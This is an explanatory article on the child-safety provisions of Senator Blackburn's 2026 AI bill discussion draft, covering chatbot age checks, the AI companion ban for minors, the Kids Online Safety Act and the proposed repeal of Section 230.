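# Child safety provisions in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft

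## What the draft is and which parts concern children

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States federal law on artificial intelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released it as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. It would bar people under 18 from AI companions, which are chatbots whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, and require chatbot companies to check every user's age. Social media platforms, online games, messaging apps and video streaming services would have to take reasonable care that their design features do not harm users under 17. The draft would also let federal and state officials and injured people sue the developers of AI systems that cause harm.

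A discussion draft is bill text that a member of Congress publishes for comment before formally introducing it. When a bill is introduced, it receives a number and usually goes to a committee. The text from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose formal title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, already has the standard wording that Blackburn "introduced the following bill" on its first page, but the bill number and committee name are blank. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* confirmed that she had not yet introduced it, and no company has to follow the draft. Eight days after the release, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) that the bill had still not been introduced, and expected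 revisions, perhaps large ones, before any vote.

At a Senate hearing on the day of the draft's release, Blackburn said President Trump had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this as just a guideline" for the discussion. When Roll Call asked for comment, a White House spokesperson mentioned productive conversations with legislators but did not directly address her proposal. The president's name in the bill's title is therefore weak evidence that he supports its contents.

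Blackburn has served in both houses of Congress and has long criticized social media companies. She also opposed suggestions from Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and others to limit state regulation of AI without a federal law to replace it. She was running for governor of Tennessee when she released the draft. She won on 3 November 2026 and will be the state's first female governor (Bacallao, 2026, *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin*). She takes office in January and gives up her Senate seat (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*), so any later version of the bill will need another senator to sponsor it.

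### From the executive order to the draft

The draft grew out of Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs federal agencies, so a president generally needs Congress to pass a national standard that binds companies and overrides state laws. In the order, Trump complained of 50 different state regimes and said his administration must work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". He wrote that the resulting framework should also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. He told two of his advisers to prepare a recommendation for legislation, but not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety.

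Eight days later, Blackburn published a section-by-section summary of the bill she intended to write, but not the bill text. Her office's press release, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), grouped the bill's contents under "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. These match the four aims in Trump's order almost item by item, except that censorship is presented as a problem for conservatives in particular.

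Between December and March, the children's part of the proposal moved, on the whole, away from prescribed procedures and towards liability in court. In December Blackburn proposed to reform Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post on them, to encourage filtering technology and make services tell their users that parental controls are available. In March she proposed to repeal the law. The December list of children's items also included regular risk assessments by AI platforms, and a ban on the spread of sexual material harmful to minors by what she called systemically important platforms. The March list omits both and includes lawsuits against AI developers over defective products, which were not among the children's items in December.

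The draft Blackburn released on 18 March 2026 runs to 291 pages, divided into 17 titles. Two days later the White House issued its own non-binding framework of recommendations to Congress. Latham & Watkins describe it as a "wish list" with seven pillars, the first of which concerns children. The White House wanted parents to have controls over privacy, screen time and content, and it wanted features against sexual exploitation and self-harm on platforms that minors are likely to use. It also asked for age checks, though a parent's statement of a child's age could be enough. Blackburn's first example of an acceptable check is a government-issued identity document. The White House also went further than she did on displacing state AI laws.

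### The five titles

The release that the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn published with the text, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), kept the four headings and added a fifth on innovation. The creators heading covers copyright and digital copies of a person's voice or face. The conservatives heading covers audits of AI systems for political bias and limits on which language models federal agencies may buy. The communities heading covers reports on jobs lost to AI, the electricity costs of data centers, and a federal program to test advanced systems.

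The release lists five items under children, without numbering them. They correspond to Titles I, III, IV, V and VII in the new section-by-section summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, which uses the bill's formal name and nearly the same sentences. Blackburn took four of the five from existing bills, whose sponsors Roll Call identified.

| Title | What it would do | Sponsor of the earlier bill |
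|---|---|---|
| I (duty of care) | Make chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | – |
| III (Sunset Section 230 Act) | Repeal Section 230 | Lindsey Graham, Republican |
| IV (Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA) | Make platforms take care over features that keep minors online, and offer safeguards to minors and tools to parents | Marsha Blackburn, Republican |
| V (GUARD Act) | Require age checks for chatbot users and shut minors out of AI companions | Josh Hawley, Republican |
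| VII (AI LEAD Act) | Let officials and private people sue over harm from AI systems | Dick Durbin, Democrat |

Only Titles IV and V are mainly about minors, and the age checks in Title V would apply to adults too. The duty in Title I protects chatbot users of every age. Title III would change the legal position of every website that hosts other people's posts, whether or not children visit it, and Title VII would let injured adults sue as well as injured children. Someone could want all the draft's protections for minors and still object to Title III, so anyone counting supporters and opponents of "the children's provisions" needs to be clear about which provisions are included.

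In both press releases, Blackburn's office also described the duty of care more broadly than the draft does, saying it falls on "AI developers". Section 101 applies it only to developers of AI chatbots, meaning software that takes open-ended input and produces responses not fully set in advance. The definition excludes tools that can give only limited replies within a narrow purpose. A firm whose AI sorts job applications would have no duty under Title I, and the developer of a shop's help bot that can discuss only deliveries probably wouldn't either.

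### Legal terms

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for help with dieting, follows its suggestions for months and develops an eating disorder. Under Title I, that harm alone would not put the developer in breach. The developer would be in breach only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and if a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the developer could foresee the harm and that the chatbot's design, development or operation contributed to it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would help define reasonable care by writing rules on minimum safeguards.

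The FTC would also enforce the duty. Titles I and IV would treat a violation as if the company had broken an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This approach is common in federal consumer law and lets the agency use its existing investigators, procedures and penalties. Title V would give federal enforcement of the chatbot rules to the US Attorney General.

Under Titles I, IV and V, a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) could also sue *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), meaning that the state brings the case on behalf of its residents. The family of the 15-year-old would not have to hire a lawyer or be a party to the case. Under Title I, the state could ask a court to stop the practice and could seek compensation for residents. It would normally have to notify the FTC before filing, and it could not start a case against a company while the FTC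 had one pending against that company for violating the same title.

To sue for itself, the family would use Title VII, the only one of the five titles that expressly gives private people a right to sue, alone or as a class. Titles I, IV and V name only public officials as enforcers.

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal rule can set a floor, which lets states protect people more, or a ceiling, which does not. Title IV sets a floor, displacing state laws only where they conflict with it and letting states give minors greater protection. Title V similarly preserves any state law that protects chatbot users at least as much as it does. These clauses are in tension with Blackburn's call for "one federal rulebook", since a company may still face stricter rules in some states than in others.

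Section 230 is an obstacle to many lawsuits against online services. When one user's post harms another user, it usually protects the service that hosted the post. Repeal would remove that defense, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the service had broken some other law.

Courts might strike down parts of such a broad statute, so the draft has a severability clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if they do. For instance, a ruling against the age checks would leave KOSA and the duty of care in place.

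### Three age lines

The draft has no single definition of a child. Title IV defines a "child" as a person under 13 and a "minor" as a person under 17. Title V defines a minor as anyone under 18, and Title VII has some special rules for people under 18. Titles I and III have no age cutoff.

The draft would give parents more control when a child is under 13. If a platform knows that a user is under 13, it would have to turn on parental tools by default and let parents change the account's settings, and it could not conduct market research on that user. For users aged 13 to 16, parents could view the privacy and account settings, restrict purchases and limit time on the platform, and market research would require a parent's consent.

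The draft's age limits differ by title. A 17-year-old is not a minor under Title IV, so a video platform would not have to limit autoplay for her by default or offer her parents any tools, and it could do market research on her without asking them. Title V treats her as a minor until she turns 18, so a company offering an AI companion would have to keep her out once an age check showed her age. If she sued under Title VII over harm from an AI system, the developer would find it harder to argue that the danger was obvious, because the draft presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. The four-year period for filing her suit would not start until her eighteenth birthday.

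A social network with a built-in companion would have to apply both age cutoffs to the same account. It could treat a 17-year-old as an adult when choosing videos for her feed, but would have to treat her as a minor when she tried to open the companion. Title IV applies where a platform knows that a user is a minor, or where the circumstances fairly imply it, and expressly does not require age verification, while Title V does. The draft contains no explanation for the different age cutoffs. The mismatch between the titles probably arose because Blackburn's office assembled the draft from bills that different senators had written separately.

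### Start dates

The provisions would take effect at different times after enactment. Titles I, V and VII would follow the default in section 1703, which is 180 days. After 1 year, Title IV would require platforms that rank content using data their users did not supply for that purpose to disclose this and offer an alternative. Title IV's main KOSA duties would begin after 18 months. The repeal of Section 230 would take effect after 2 years.

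The chatbot companies would therefore have the least time to prepare. On day 180 they would have to freeze every existing account until its user passed an age check. The duty of care in Title I would begin the same day, but the draft sets no deadline for the FTC's rules on minimum safeguards, so developers might owe reasonable care for some time before the agency defined the minimum. Platforms under KOSA would have longer to prepare, but perhaps without much official help, because the deadline for the FTC's guidance is 18 months, when most of their duties start.

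For six months after that, KOSA and Section 230 would both be in force. Blackburn kept a clause in KOSA under which nothing in its main part changes the meaning or scope of Section 230. That reassurance is sensible in a stand-alone bill but odd in this draft, which repeals Section 230 in the preceding title. Congress may take up the pieces separately. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee had advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots.

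## The rules for AI chatbots and companions

Title V of the draft would require anyone who offers an AI chatbot to give every user an account, check the user's age and display certain notices. If the check showed that a user was under 18, the provider would have to block that user from its AI companions, but not from its other chatbots. Blackburn took the wording almost unchanged from the version of the GUARD Act that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. A Senate committee has since rewritten that bill, so some current descriptions of the GUARD Act do not match Blackburn's draft.

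### What counts as a companion

The draft's definition of an AI chatbot excludes a narrow-purpose tool only if the tool gives nothing but "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on a range of topics outside its purpose. The draft does not define "contextualized replies".

The draft defines an AI companion as an AI chatbot that adapts to its user, responds in a human-like way and is "designed to encourage or facilitate the simulation of" friendship, companionship, therapy or other personal or emotional contact. Nearly every current chatbot gives human-like responses, so whether one counts as a companion usually depends on the design requirement.

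An app in which a user chats for months with an invented boyfriend is the easy case, because the company sells simulated companionship and could hardly argue that it designed the app for something else.

A shop's help bot that can discuss only orders and returns is probably not an AI chatbot, so it cannot be a companion either. But if the shop built the bot on a general language model with instructions to stick to orders, and customers could still get it to plan a holiday, the bot would not be "unable" to leave its purpose. The shop would then have to check the age of everyone who used it.

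A homework tutor that can only do algebra has a narrow purpose, but one that covers every school subject probably doesn't, so its developer would have to check users' ages. A tutor is probably not a companion, because its developer designed it to teach, but it could count as one if it took the form of a cartoon friend who asked about the child's day.

A general assistant such as ChatGPT is clearly an AI chatbot, but it is unclear whether it is also a companion. This may be the most important open question in Title V, since the answer would decide whether teenagers could use the best-known AI products at all. The word "facilitate" favors a broad reading, because it only means to make something easier. The definition also doesn't depend on a product's primary purpose. If a company knows that many people confide in its assistant, trains it to answer them warmly and lets it play a friend on request,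 a prosecutor could argue that the company designed it partly to facilitate simulated friendship. The company would answer that it designed a tool for general work and that some customers chose to use it for companionship.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the definition in the original GUARD Act broadly and argued that it would easily cover ChatGPT. In April 2026, EFF went further, arguing that a homework helper that says "good question" or a customer service bot that says it is sorry about a problem might count as facilitating interpersonal interaction.

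These last two examples are weaker than the one about ChatGPT. EFF's April paraphrase of the definition leaves out the word "simulation", which suggests a pretend relationship more than good manners. If politeness were enough, almost every chatbot would be a companion, and a separate rule for companions would serve little purpose. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. EFF also doesn't mention the exclusion for narrow-purpose tools, which would protect many customer service bots.

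Even so, companies might act on the broad reading. A company could owe up to $100,000 per violation for letting minors use an assistant that a court later called a companion, but it would owe nothing under Title V for shutting minors out of a product that was not a companion. This makes EFF's prediction that cautious companies will block teenagers plausible, even if the courts would eventually side with the companies. The US Attorney General could reduce the uncertainty by issuing regulations, which the draft allows but does not require.

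### Accounts and age checks

The duties apply to any "covered entity", which Title V defines as any person who owns, operates or otherwise makes available an AI chatbot to individuals in the United States. This definition has no minimum size. It replaces the draft's general definition, which covers only organizations above thresholds that the FTC would set, such as annual revenue of more than $500 million. Under Title V, a student who put a chatbot on a personal website would have the same duties as OpenAI. An employer would apparently have to check the ages of staff who used an internal chatbot, even if it employed only adults.

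Everyone would need an account to use a chatbot, so people could no longer try one without signing in. The next step would depend on when the user opened the account.

The company would have to freeze every existing account on the effective date, 180 days after enactment. To restore an account, it would need verifiable age data from the user, and it would then classify the user as a minor or an adult. The draft makes no exception for users who had already proved their age. A company could perhaps collect the data in advance and restore those accounts within minutes, but on a literal reading it would still have to freeze them.

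For new accounts, the company would request age data at sign-up, verify it and classify the user in the same way. It would also have to review verified accounts "periodically", but the draft sets no interval.

The company could accept a government-issued identity document or use any other commercially reasonable method that reliably and accurately shows whether a user is an adult and keeps minors from using AI companions. Having users enter a birth date or tick a box to confirm they are adults would not be enough. The company also could not assume that a user is an adult because they share an internet address or device with a verified adult, since many children share home networks and tablets with their parents.

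A less noticed clause would make the age checks more intrusive by requiring a company that used several methods to put every user through all of them. A company that estimated age from photographs and also checked documents would apparently have to demand both from everyone, including a 70-year-old whose age was obvious from the photograph. Many people would prefer a system that asked for a document only when the photograph left doubt.

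The company could collect only the minimum personal data needed to verify age or stay in compliance. It would have to encrypt the data in transit, protect it against unauthorized access and delete it when no longer reasonably necessary. It could not sell or share the data. EFF pointed out that the periodic reviews work against these limits, because a company must either keep the sensitive data for the next review or collect it again.

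The data rules in Title V also leave a gap for outside vendors. A company could hire another firm to run the checks and would remain liable for the result, but the rules bind only the "covered entity", and a verification firm that offered no chatbot of its own would not be one. Other privacy laws might still apply to that firm, and the chatbot company could impose limits by contract, but Title V itself would not stop the firm from keeping a copy of a user's passport.

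How accurate the available checks are, and whether courts would allow them, are separate questions that a later section takes up.

### What a chatbot would have to disclose

At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, a chatbot would have to display a clear notice that it is an AI system and not a human. The company would also have to program it not to claim to be human or answer deceptively when a user asks whether it is. These requirements would apply to conversations with adults as well as minors.

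The sentence about claiming to be human is ambiguous. If the words "when asked" apply to all of it, a history program could let a chatbot speak as Abraham Lincoln as long as it answered truthfully when a pupil asked whether it was a person. If they apply only to the part about deceptive answers, the Lincoln character might break the law by saying he was born in Kentucky.

No chatbot could represent itself, directly or indirectly, as a licensed professional such as a therapist, physician, lawyer or financial advisor. At the start of each conversation and at reasonably regular intervals, it would have to state that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional for such advice. A chatbot could still discuss a rash or a rental contract after displaying the notice. The requirement has no exception for specialized products,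 so even a chatbot a clinic built to deliver therapy exercises would have to say that it does not provide psychological services.

That clinic's chatbot would probably count as a companion, because the definition expressly includes "therapeutic communication", and the clinic would then have to bar everyone under 18 from using it. The draft contains no exception for use under a doctor's supervision.

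### What would happen to a 16-year-old's account

Suppose the draft became law on 1 January 2027. A 16-year-old has one account with a company whose app offers both a general assistant and a companion character. She uses the assistant for physics homework and talks to the companion in the evenings.

On 30 June the company freezes her account. The draft does not define "freeze", so it is unclear whether she can still read or download her old conversations. To restore the account, she has to supply age data that the company can verify. Typing in her birth date is not enough, and neither is her mother's verified account on the same tablet.

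Title V allows minors to use ordinary chatbots, but only after an age check. A 16-year-old could use a passport or driver's license, but she is less likely than an adult to have either. If she has neither, the company needs another acceptable method, and if it cannot find one, she loses the chatbot's help with physics along with her AI companion.

Once the company has classified her as a minor, it can restore her access to the assistant if the assistant is not itself a companion. It must still block her from the companion character, even if her mother approves. The technology policy think tank ITIF criticized the bill for this in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), arguing that a rule for all minors ignores differences in maturity, even between two 16-year-olds.

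The ban applies when the age check "determines" that someone is a minor, so if a reasonable check wrongly classified the girl as an adult, the company would probably not have broken the ban by letting her in. The company would have to lock out a 19-year-old whom a check wrongly classified as a minor, and as EFF noted, the bill gives him no right of appeal. The company could let him try again, but nothing in Title V would require it to.

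The girl would not automatically gain access to the companion on her eighteenth birthday either. The draft has no procedure for reclassifying minors when they become adults, so she would probably have to wait for a periodic review or ask the company for a new age check.

### The two criminal offenses

Title V would also add two crimes to the federal criminal code. Each would apply to a person who designs, develops or makes available an AI chatbot, and would carry a fine of up to $100,000 per offense and no prison term. Because the wording covers designing and developing, a prosecutor could in principle charge an individual engineer as well as the company.

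The sexual solicitation offense covers chatbots that pose a risk of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to create or send images of it. The other offense covers chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce suicide, self-injury without suicidal intent, or imminent physical or sexual violence. This offense has no age limit, so a company could commit it through a chatbot that only adults used.

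For either crime, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the relevant fact about the chatbot or acted with "reckless disregard" for it. The draft does not define the phrase, which in criminal law generally means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A developer who had no reason to suspect a problem would not be guilty.

For the solicitation offense, however, the developer only has to know of a "risk", and the draft doesn't say how large that risk must be. Suppose a company tests its chatbot with 100,000 hostile prompts, and in three cases the chatbot makes a sexual request to a supposed 14-year-old. The company fixes what it can and releases the product, knowing that some risk remains. Read literally, the offense could cover that company, while a competitor that had tested nothing might argue that it knew of no risk. A prosecutor would probably choose a worse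 case, but the wording gives careful companies little assurance.

The suicide and violence offense requires more than a risk, since the chatbot must actually encourage, promote or coerce the act. But it covers a broad range of acts. The draft refers to "physical" violence without requiring that the violence be unlawful, so a chatbot that urged a woman to fight off an attacker could be covered. The draft also makes no exception for fiction, or for a conversation with a terminally ill adult in a state where assisted dying is legal.

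Senator Hawley's description of the crimes was narrower than the text. His office's release, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), said the bill would create crimes for companies that "make AI for minors" that solicits or produces sexual content. Senator Blumenthal's office used the same sentence in *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. The text does not require that a company make the chatbot for minors, and the sentence omits the suicide and violence offense.

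### Civil penalties

Breaches of the rules on accounts, age checks, notices and companions are civil matters. The US Attorney General could ask a court to stop a violation, order restitution and impose a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. Unlike the crimes, these violations require no proof of knowledge or recklessness.

The draft says that each violation is separate but does not explain how to count them. A company that left 10,000 accounts unfrozen on the effective date would face a maximum of $1 billion if each account were a violation, or $100,000 if the failure to freeze them were a single violation. It is also unclear how to count offenses for the criminal fines, but the draft forbids designing, developing or offering a chatbot, which suggests one offense per product rather than one per conversation.

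State attorneys general could also sue, but only for a court order, so EFF was wrong to describe the fines as enforceable by every state.

### From the original GUARD Act to the rewritten one

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act as S. 3062 on 28 October 2025, at a press conference with parents of children who had died by suicide or harmed themselves. The bill would keep minors out of every AI companion, including those that companies aimed at adults. This is stricter than Hawley's description of the bill, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025): "No AI chatbot companion should be targeted at children who are younger than 18".

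Blackburn's draft repeats the definitions, duties, crimes and penalties of S. 3062, a bill she cosponsors, with changes mainly to section numbers and cross-references. It omits the bill's opening findings, in which Congress would declare that protecting children from these chatbots is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in their strictest test for laws that restrict speech. The omission may matter little, because courts do not have to accept such a declaration.

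On 30 April 2026, six weeks after Blackburn released the draft, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended GUARD Act, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), replaces the whole October version. Representatives Blake Moore of Utah and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina introduced a House bill, H.R. 8623, the same day. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), keeps the original wording, including the findings, so it matches Title V on every point in this table.

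| | Title V and H.R. 8623 | S. 3062 as the committee reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a companion | What the developer designed the chatbot to do | How the chatbot behaves towards the user |
| Accounts and age checks | For every AI chatbot | For AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual offense | Chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or gives them sexual material |
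| Suicide and violence offense | Users of any age | Minors only |
| Who can commit the offenses | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | Anyone who offers it to the public |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The change to age checks would affect the most people. Under the committee's text, an adult could use an ordinary assistant without an account or an identity document, and the 16-year-old could keep getting physics help if she had a separate account for it. Only her companion account would be frozen until she could prove that she was an adult. An employer's internal chatbot would also no longer be covered, because the new version applies only to chatbots that are publicly available to consumers.

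The committee's definition of a companion requires the chatbot to simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must do this by persistently expressing affection or attachment, by engaging in exchanges in which the user discloses emotions, or by having a lasting persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

The new definition removes most of the doubt about the homework tutor that says "good question". The general assistant is less clear, since a user who tells it about a divorce is making an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply might be enough to simulate emotional interaction. A company could point to the product's intended purpose under the original definition, but now the answer could depend on what users choose to talk about. EFF acknowledged that the rewrite had dealt with some of its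 broadest concerns but still found the definition unclear at the margins, again citing a customer service bot that responds to frustration with empathy. Because the committee kept the exclusion for narrow-purpose bots, that example applies only to bots that can go beyond their narrow purpose.

The committee also let companies check age using information from a bank account, a phone's operating system or an app store, if it originally came from a verified identity document. It dropped the clause that requires every user to go through every method, and it extended the data rules to outside vendors, which closes the gap in Title V. Vendors with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could not do the age checks.

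The committee based the criminal provisions on what a chatbot does instead of the open-ended "risk", and limited the violence they cover to unlawful violence. A company that had tested its product, found a rare fault and fixed it would be much less likely to face criminal liability. The higher maximum penalty partly offsets this, because a company that misjudged whether its assistant was a companion could now owe two and a half times as much per violation.

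Readers therefore need to check which version of the GUARD Act a writer means. K-12 Dive, a news site about schools, reported the committee's vote but described a bill with age checks for all chatbot users and fines of $100,000. That description is still accurate for those parts of Title V and the House bill, but not for the text the committee sent to the Senate.

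## The Kids Online Safety Act, from 2022 to the draft

Since 2022, Blackburn and Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have promoted the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which is now Title IV of the draft. The Senate passed a version in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Over those years the sponsors rewrote the bill's central duty to answer critics who feared it would push platforms to remove lawful speech. They also narrowed the range of services the bill covers, probably leaving out most AI chatbots.

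### The first bill and its critics

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the first version of the Kids Online Safety Act, S. 3663, on 16 February 2022. He chaired the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee and she was its senior Republican. They had led five hearings on how technology companies treat children, according to their announcement, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2022).

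The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2022) would have required platforms to act in the "best interests" of the minors who used them. Platforms would also have had to prevent and mitigate harms from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform", including the promotion of suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. The FTC and every state attorney general could have enforced the whole bill.

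Critics had strong arguments against this wording. Most material on a social network is users' posts, so a duty to reduce harm from that material is in effect a duty to hide or remove some posts. Officials in different states would also disagree about which posts harm children. LGBTQ groups feared that a hostile attorney general would treat posts about sexuality or gender identity as harmful.

The rules on parents created another risk. Platforms would have had to turn on parental tools by default for everyone under 17 and give parents whatever information they needed about a minor's use to address the listed harms. Parents might have been able to see, for example, that their 16-year-old had read about coming out.

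The Senate Commerce Committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate in December 2022 (U.S. Senate, *Kids Online Safety Act*, 2022), but that Congress ended without a vote on it. Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced the bill in May 2023 as S. 1409 and kept revising it. By July 2024 they had narrowed the duty of care to cover only design features that keep children on a platform, and had centralized enforcement at the FTC to make the standard more uniform, according to a summary from Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act One Pager July 2024* (2024).

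After the change to design features, several LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD and GLSEN, dropped their opposition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), EFF and Fight for the Future, another digital rights group, still opposed the bill.

The Senate passed KOSA in July 2024 with strong support from both parties, as part of a package, S. 2073, that would also have amended the federal children's privacy law. Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, had introduced a companion bill that April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2024). The House voted on neither bill before the Congress ended in January 2025, so the sponsors had to reintroduce their bills.

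The table compares the first bill with the text that Blackburn put in the draft.

| | S. 3663 (2022) | Title IV of the draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Act in minors' best interests | Take reasonable care over design features |
| Harms | Open-ended list | Seven listed kinds |
| Who enforces the duty | FTC and states | FTC |
| Services | Any commercial app or electronic service that minors are likely to use | Online platforms, games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use |
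| Parental tools on by default | Under 17 | Under 13 |
| Minors' messages and browsing history | No protection from disclosure to parents | Platforms need not disclose them |
| Yearly audits | All covered platforms | Large platforms for user-generated content |
| Access to platform data for outside researchers | Yes | No |

Most of these changes address a specific objection, but the last one makes it harder to tell whether the law works. The 2024 version at least called for the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how social media affects young people. Title IV includes neither that study nor the researchers' access to data, so the main evidence would come from the yearly audits.

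### Reintroduction and the House version

Blackburn became the lead sponsor when she and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill on 14 May 2025 as S. 1748, the U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025). Both parties' Senate leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, joined them as sponsors. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, still called the bill's future uncertain in *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

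The U.S. House of Representatives developed its own version, H.R. 6484, the *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), dated 5 December 2025. On 5 March 2026, a House committee approved KOSA on party lines as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act (Bloomberg Government, *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress*, 2026). Thirteen days later, Blackburn released her draft, which included the Senate version.

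The House passed an amended KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). The text has no duty of care, and Blackburn and Blumenthal criticized the House for removing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the House text with the Senate bill. The House text would require platforms to have reasonable policies and procedures to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, and financial deception. It doesn't list eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety or compulsive use, the harms that parents most often blame on the design of social media.

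The House version is stricter on some other points. It would let parents switch off direct messages for a child under 13, while the Senate bill has no specific rule on them. It would also require audits of every platform it covers, though it covers fewer kinds of service.

### The duty of care in Title IV

Section 412 would require a covered platform to take reasonable care when it creates and implements any "design feature". The draft defines this as any feature or component that will encourage or increase how often minors use the platform, how long they spend on it, or how active they are on it. Its examples are endless scrolling and autoplay, rewards for use, notifications, badges, personalized features, in-game purchases, and filters that alter a person's appearance.

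The platform would have to use that care to prevent and mitigate seven kinds of harm to people under 17:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors
- depressive and anxiety disorders, if they have verifiable, diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
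- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotic drugs, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Suppose a video app gives users a badge for every day they watch, and a 15-year-old starts staying up until three in the morning to keep her streak going. The badge is a design feature because it rewards frequent use. Her viewing could count as compulsive, which the draft defines as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major activity such as sleeping or learning. As under Title I, the FTC would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the badge contributed to it and that the company failed to take reasonable care. An example of such a failure would be if the company's own tests had linked the badges to lost sleep and it had changed nothing.

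The badge would not have to be the only cause, and the FTC would not have to prove that the company knew the user was a minor. Most other duties in Title IV depend on such knowledge, but section 412 does not mention it, so a platform could not escape the duty by choosing not to learn its users' ages.

The duty would not require a platform to stop minors from deliberately searching for or requesting content, or from reaching resources on how to prevent or reduce the listed harms. The government also could not enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express in speech protected by the First Amendment.

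State attorneys general could enforce other parts of Title IV but not this duty, so companies would mainly need to know how the FTC understood reasonable care. The draft would require the FTC to publish guidance within 18 months on several subjects, including how to identify design features and how to judge whether safeguards work, but not on what counts as reasonable care. Title I, by contrast, would require the FTC to write rules on minimum safeguards for chatbots.

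### Safeguards, reports and audits

If a platform knows that a user is a minor, section 413 would require it to offer easy-to-use safeguards. These would limit who can contact the minor, hide personal data from other users, restrict the sharing of the minor's location, and curb features such as autoplay and notifications. The platform would also have to let the minor limit time on the platform, opt out of personalized recommendations, and see posts in chronological order instead.

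Each safeguard would default to the most protective setting the platform offers, unless a parent chose otherwise. The draft is unclear on whether a 15-year-old could relax the settings herself. It requires controls to "enable or disable safeguards" and forbids interface tricks that undermine a user's choices about them, but it does not specify who may use the controls. For recommendations, the most protective setting would seem to be no personalization, but the draft describes this as an option to opt out, which suggests that personalization could be on by default.

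To decide whether the circumstances fairly implied that a user was a minor, the FTC or a state would consider, among other things, whether a reasonable person would have known it. A reasonable person would probably know that a girl is a minor if she gives her age as 25 but lists her middle school and posts about her fourteenth birthday. The platform would not have to check her age or collect new data about it. The Congressional Research Service expects that some companies would check ages anyway to be sure they were complying, and that others might change their services for all users.

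The platform would have to give parents the tools described earlier and notify the user when those tools were on. Before letting a child under 13 use its service, the platform would have to inform a parent and make reasonable efforts to obtain verifiable consent.

Instagram already makes teenagers' new accounts private by default and lets parents set daily limits, and TikTok and Snapchat have safeguards for users under 18. No federal law requires these measures, so a company could withdraw them. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some platforms' child safety features do not work as described. Title IV would require many of these safeguards and add ways to test them.

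Anyone, including a visitor without an account, could report harm to a minor. A platform with more than 10 million monthly active users in the United States would have to give a substantive answer within 10 days, and a smaller one within 21 days. If a report involved an imminent threat to a minor's safety, the platform would have to answer as promptly as needed. Platforms could not facilitate advertising of narcotic drugs, cannabis, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to users they know are minors.

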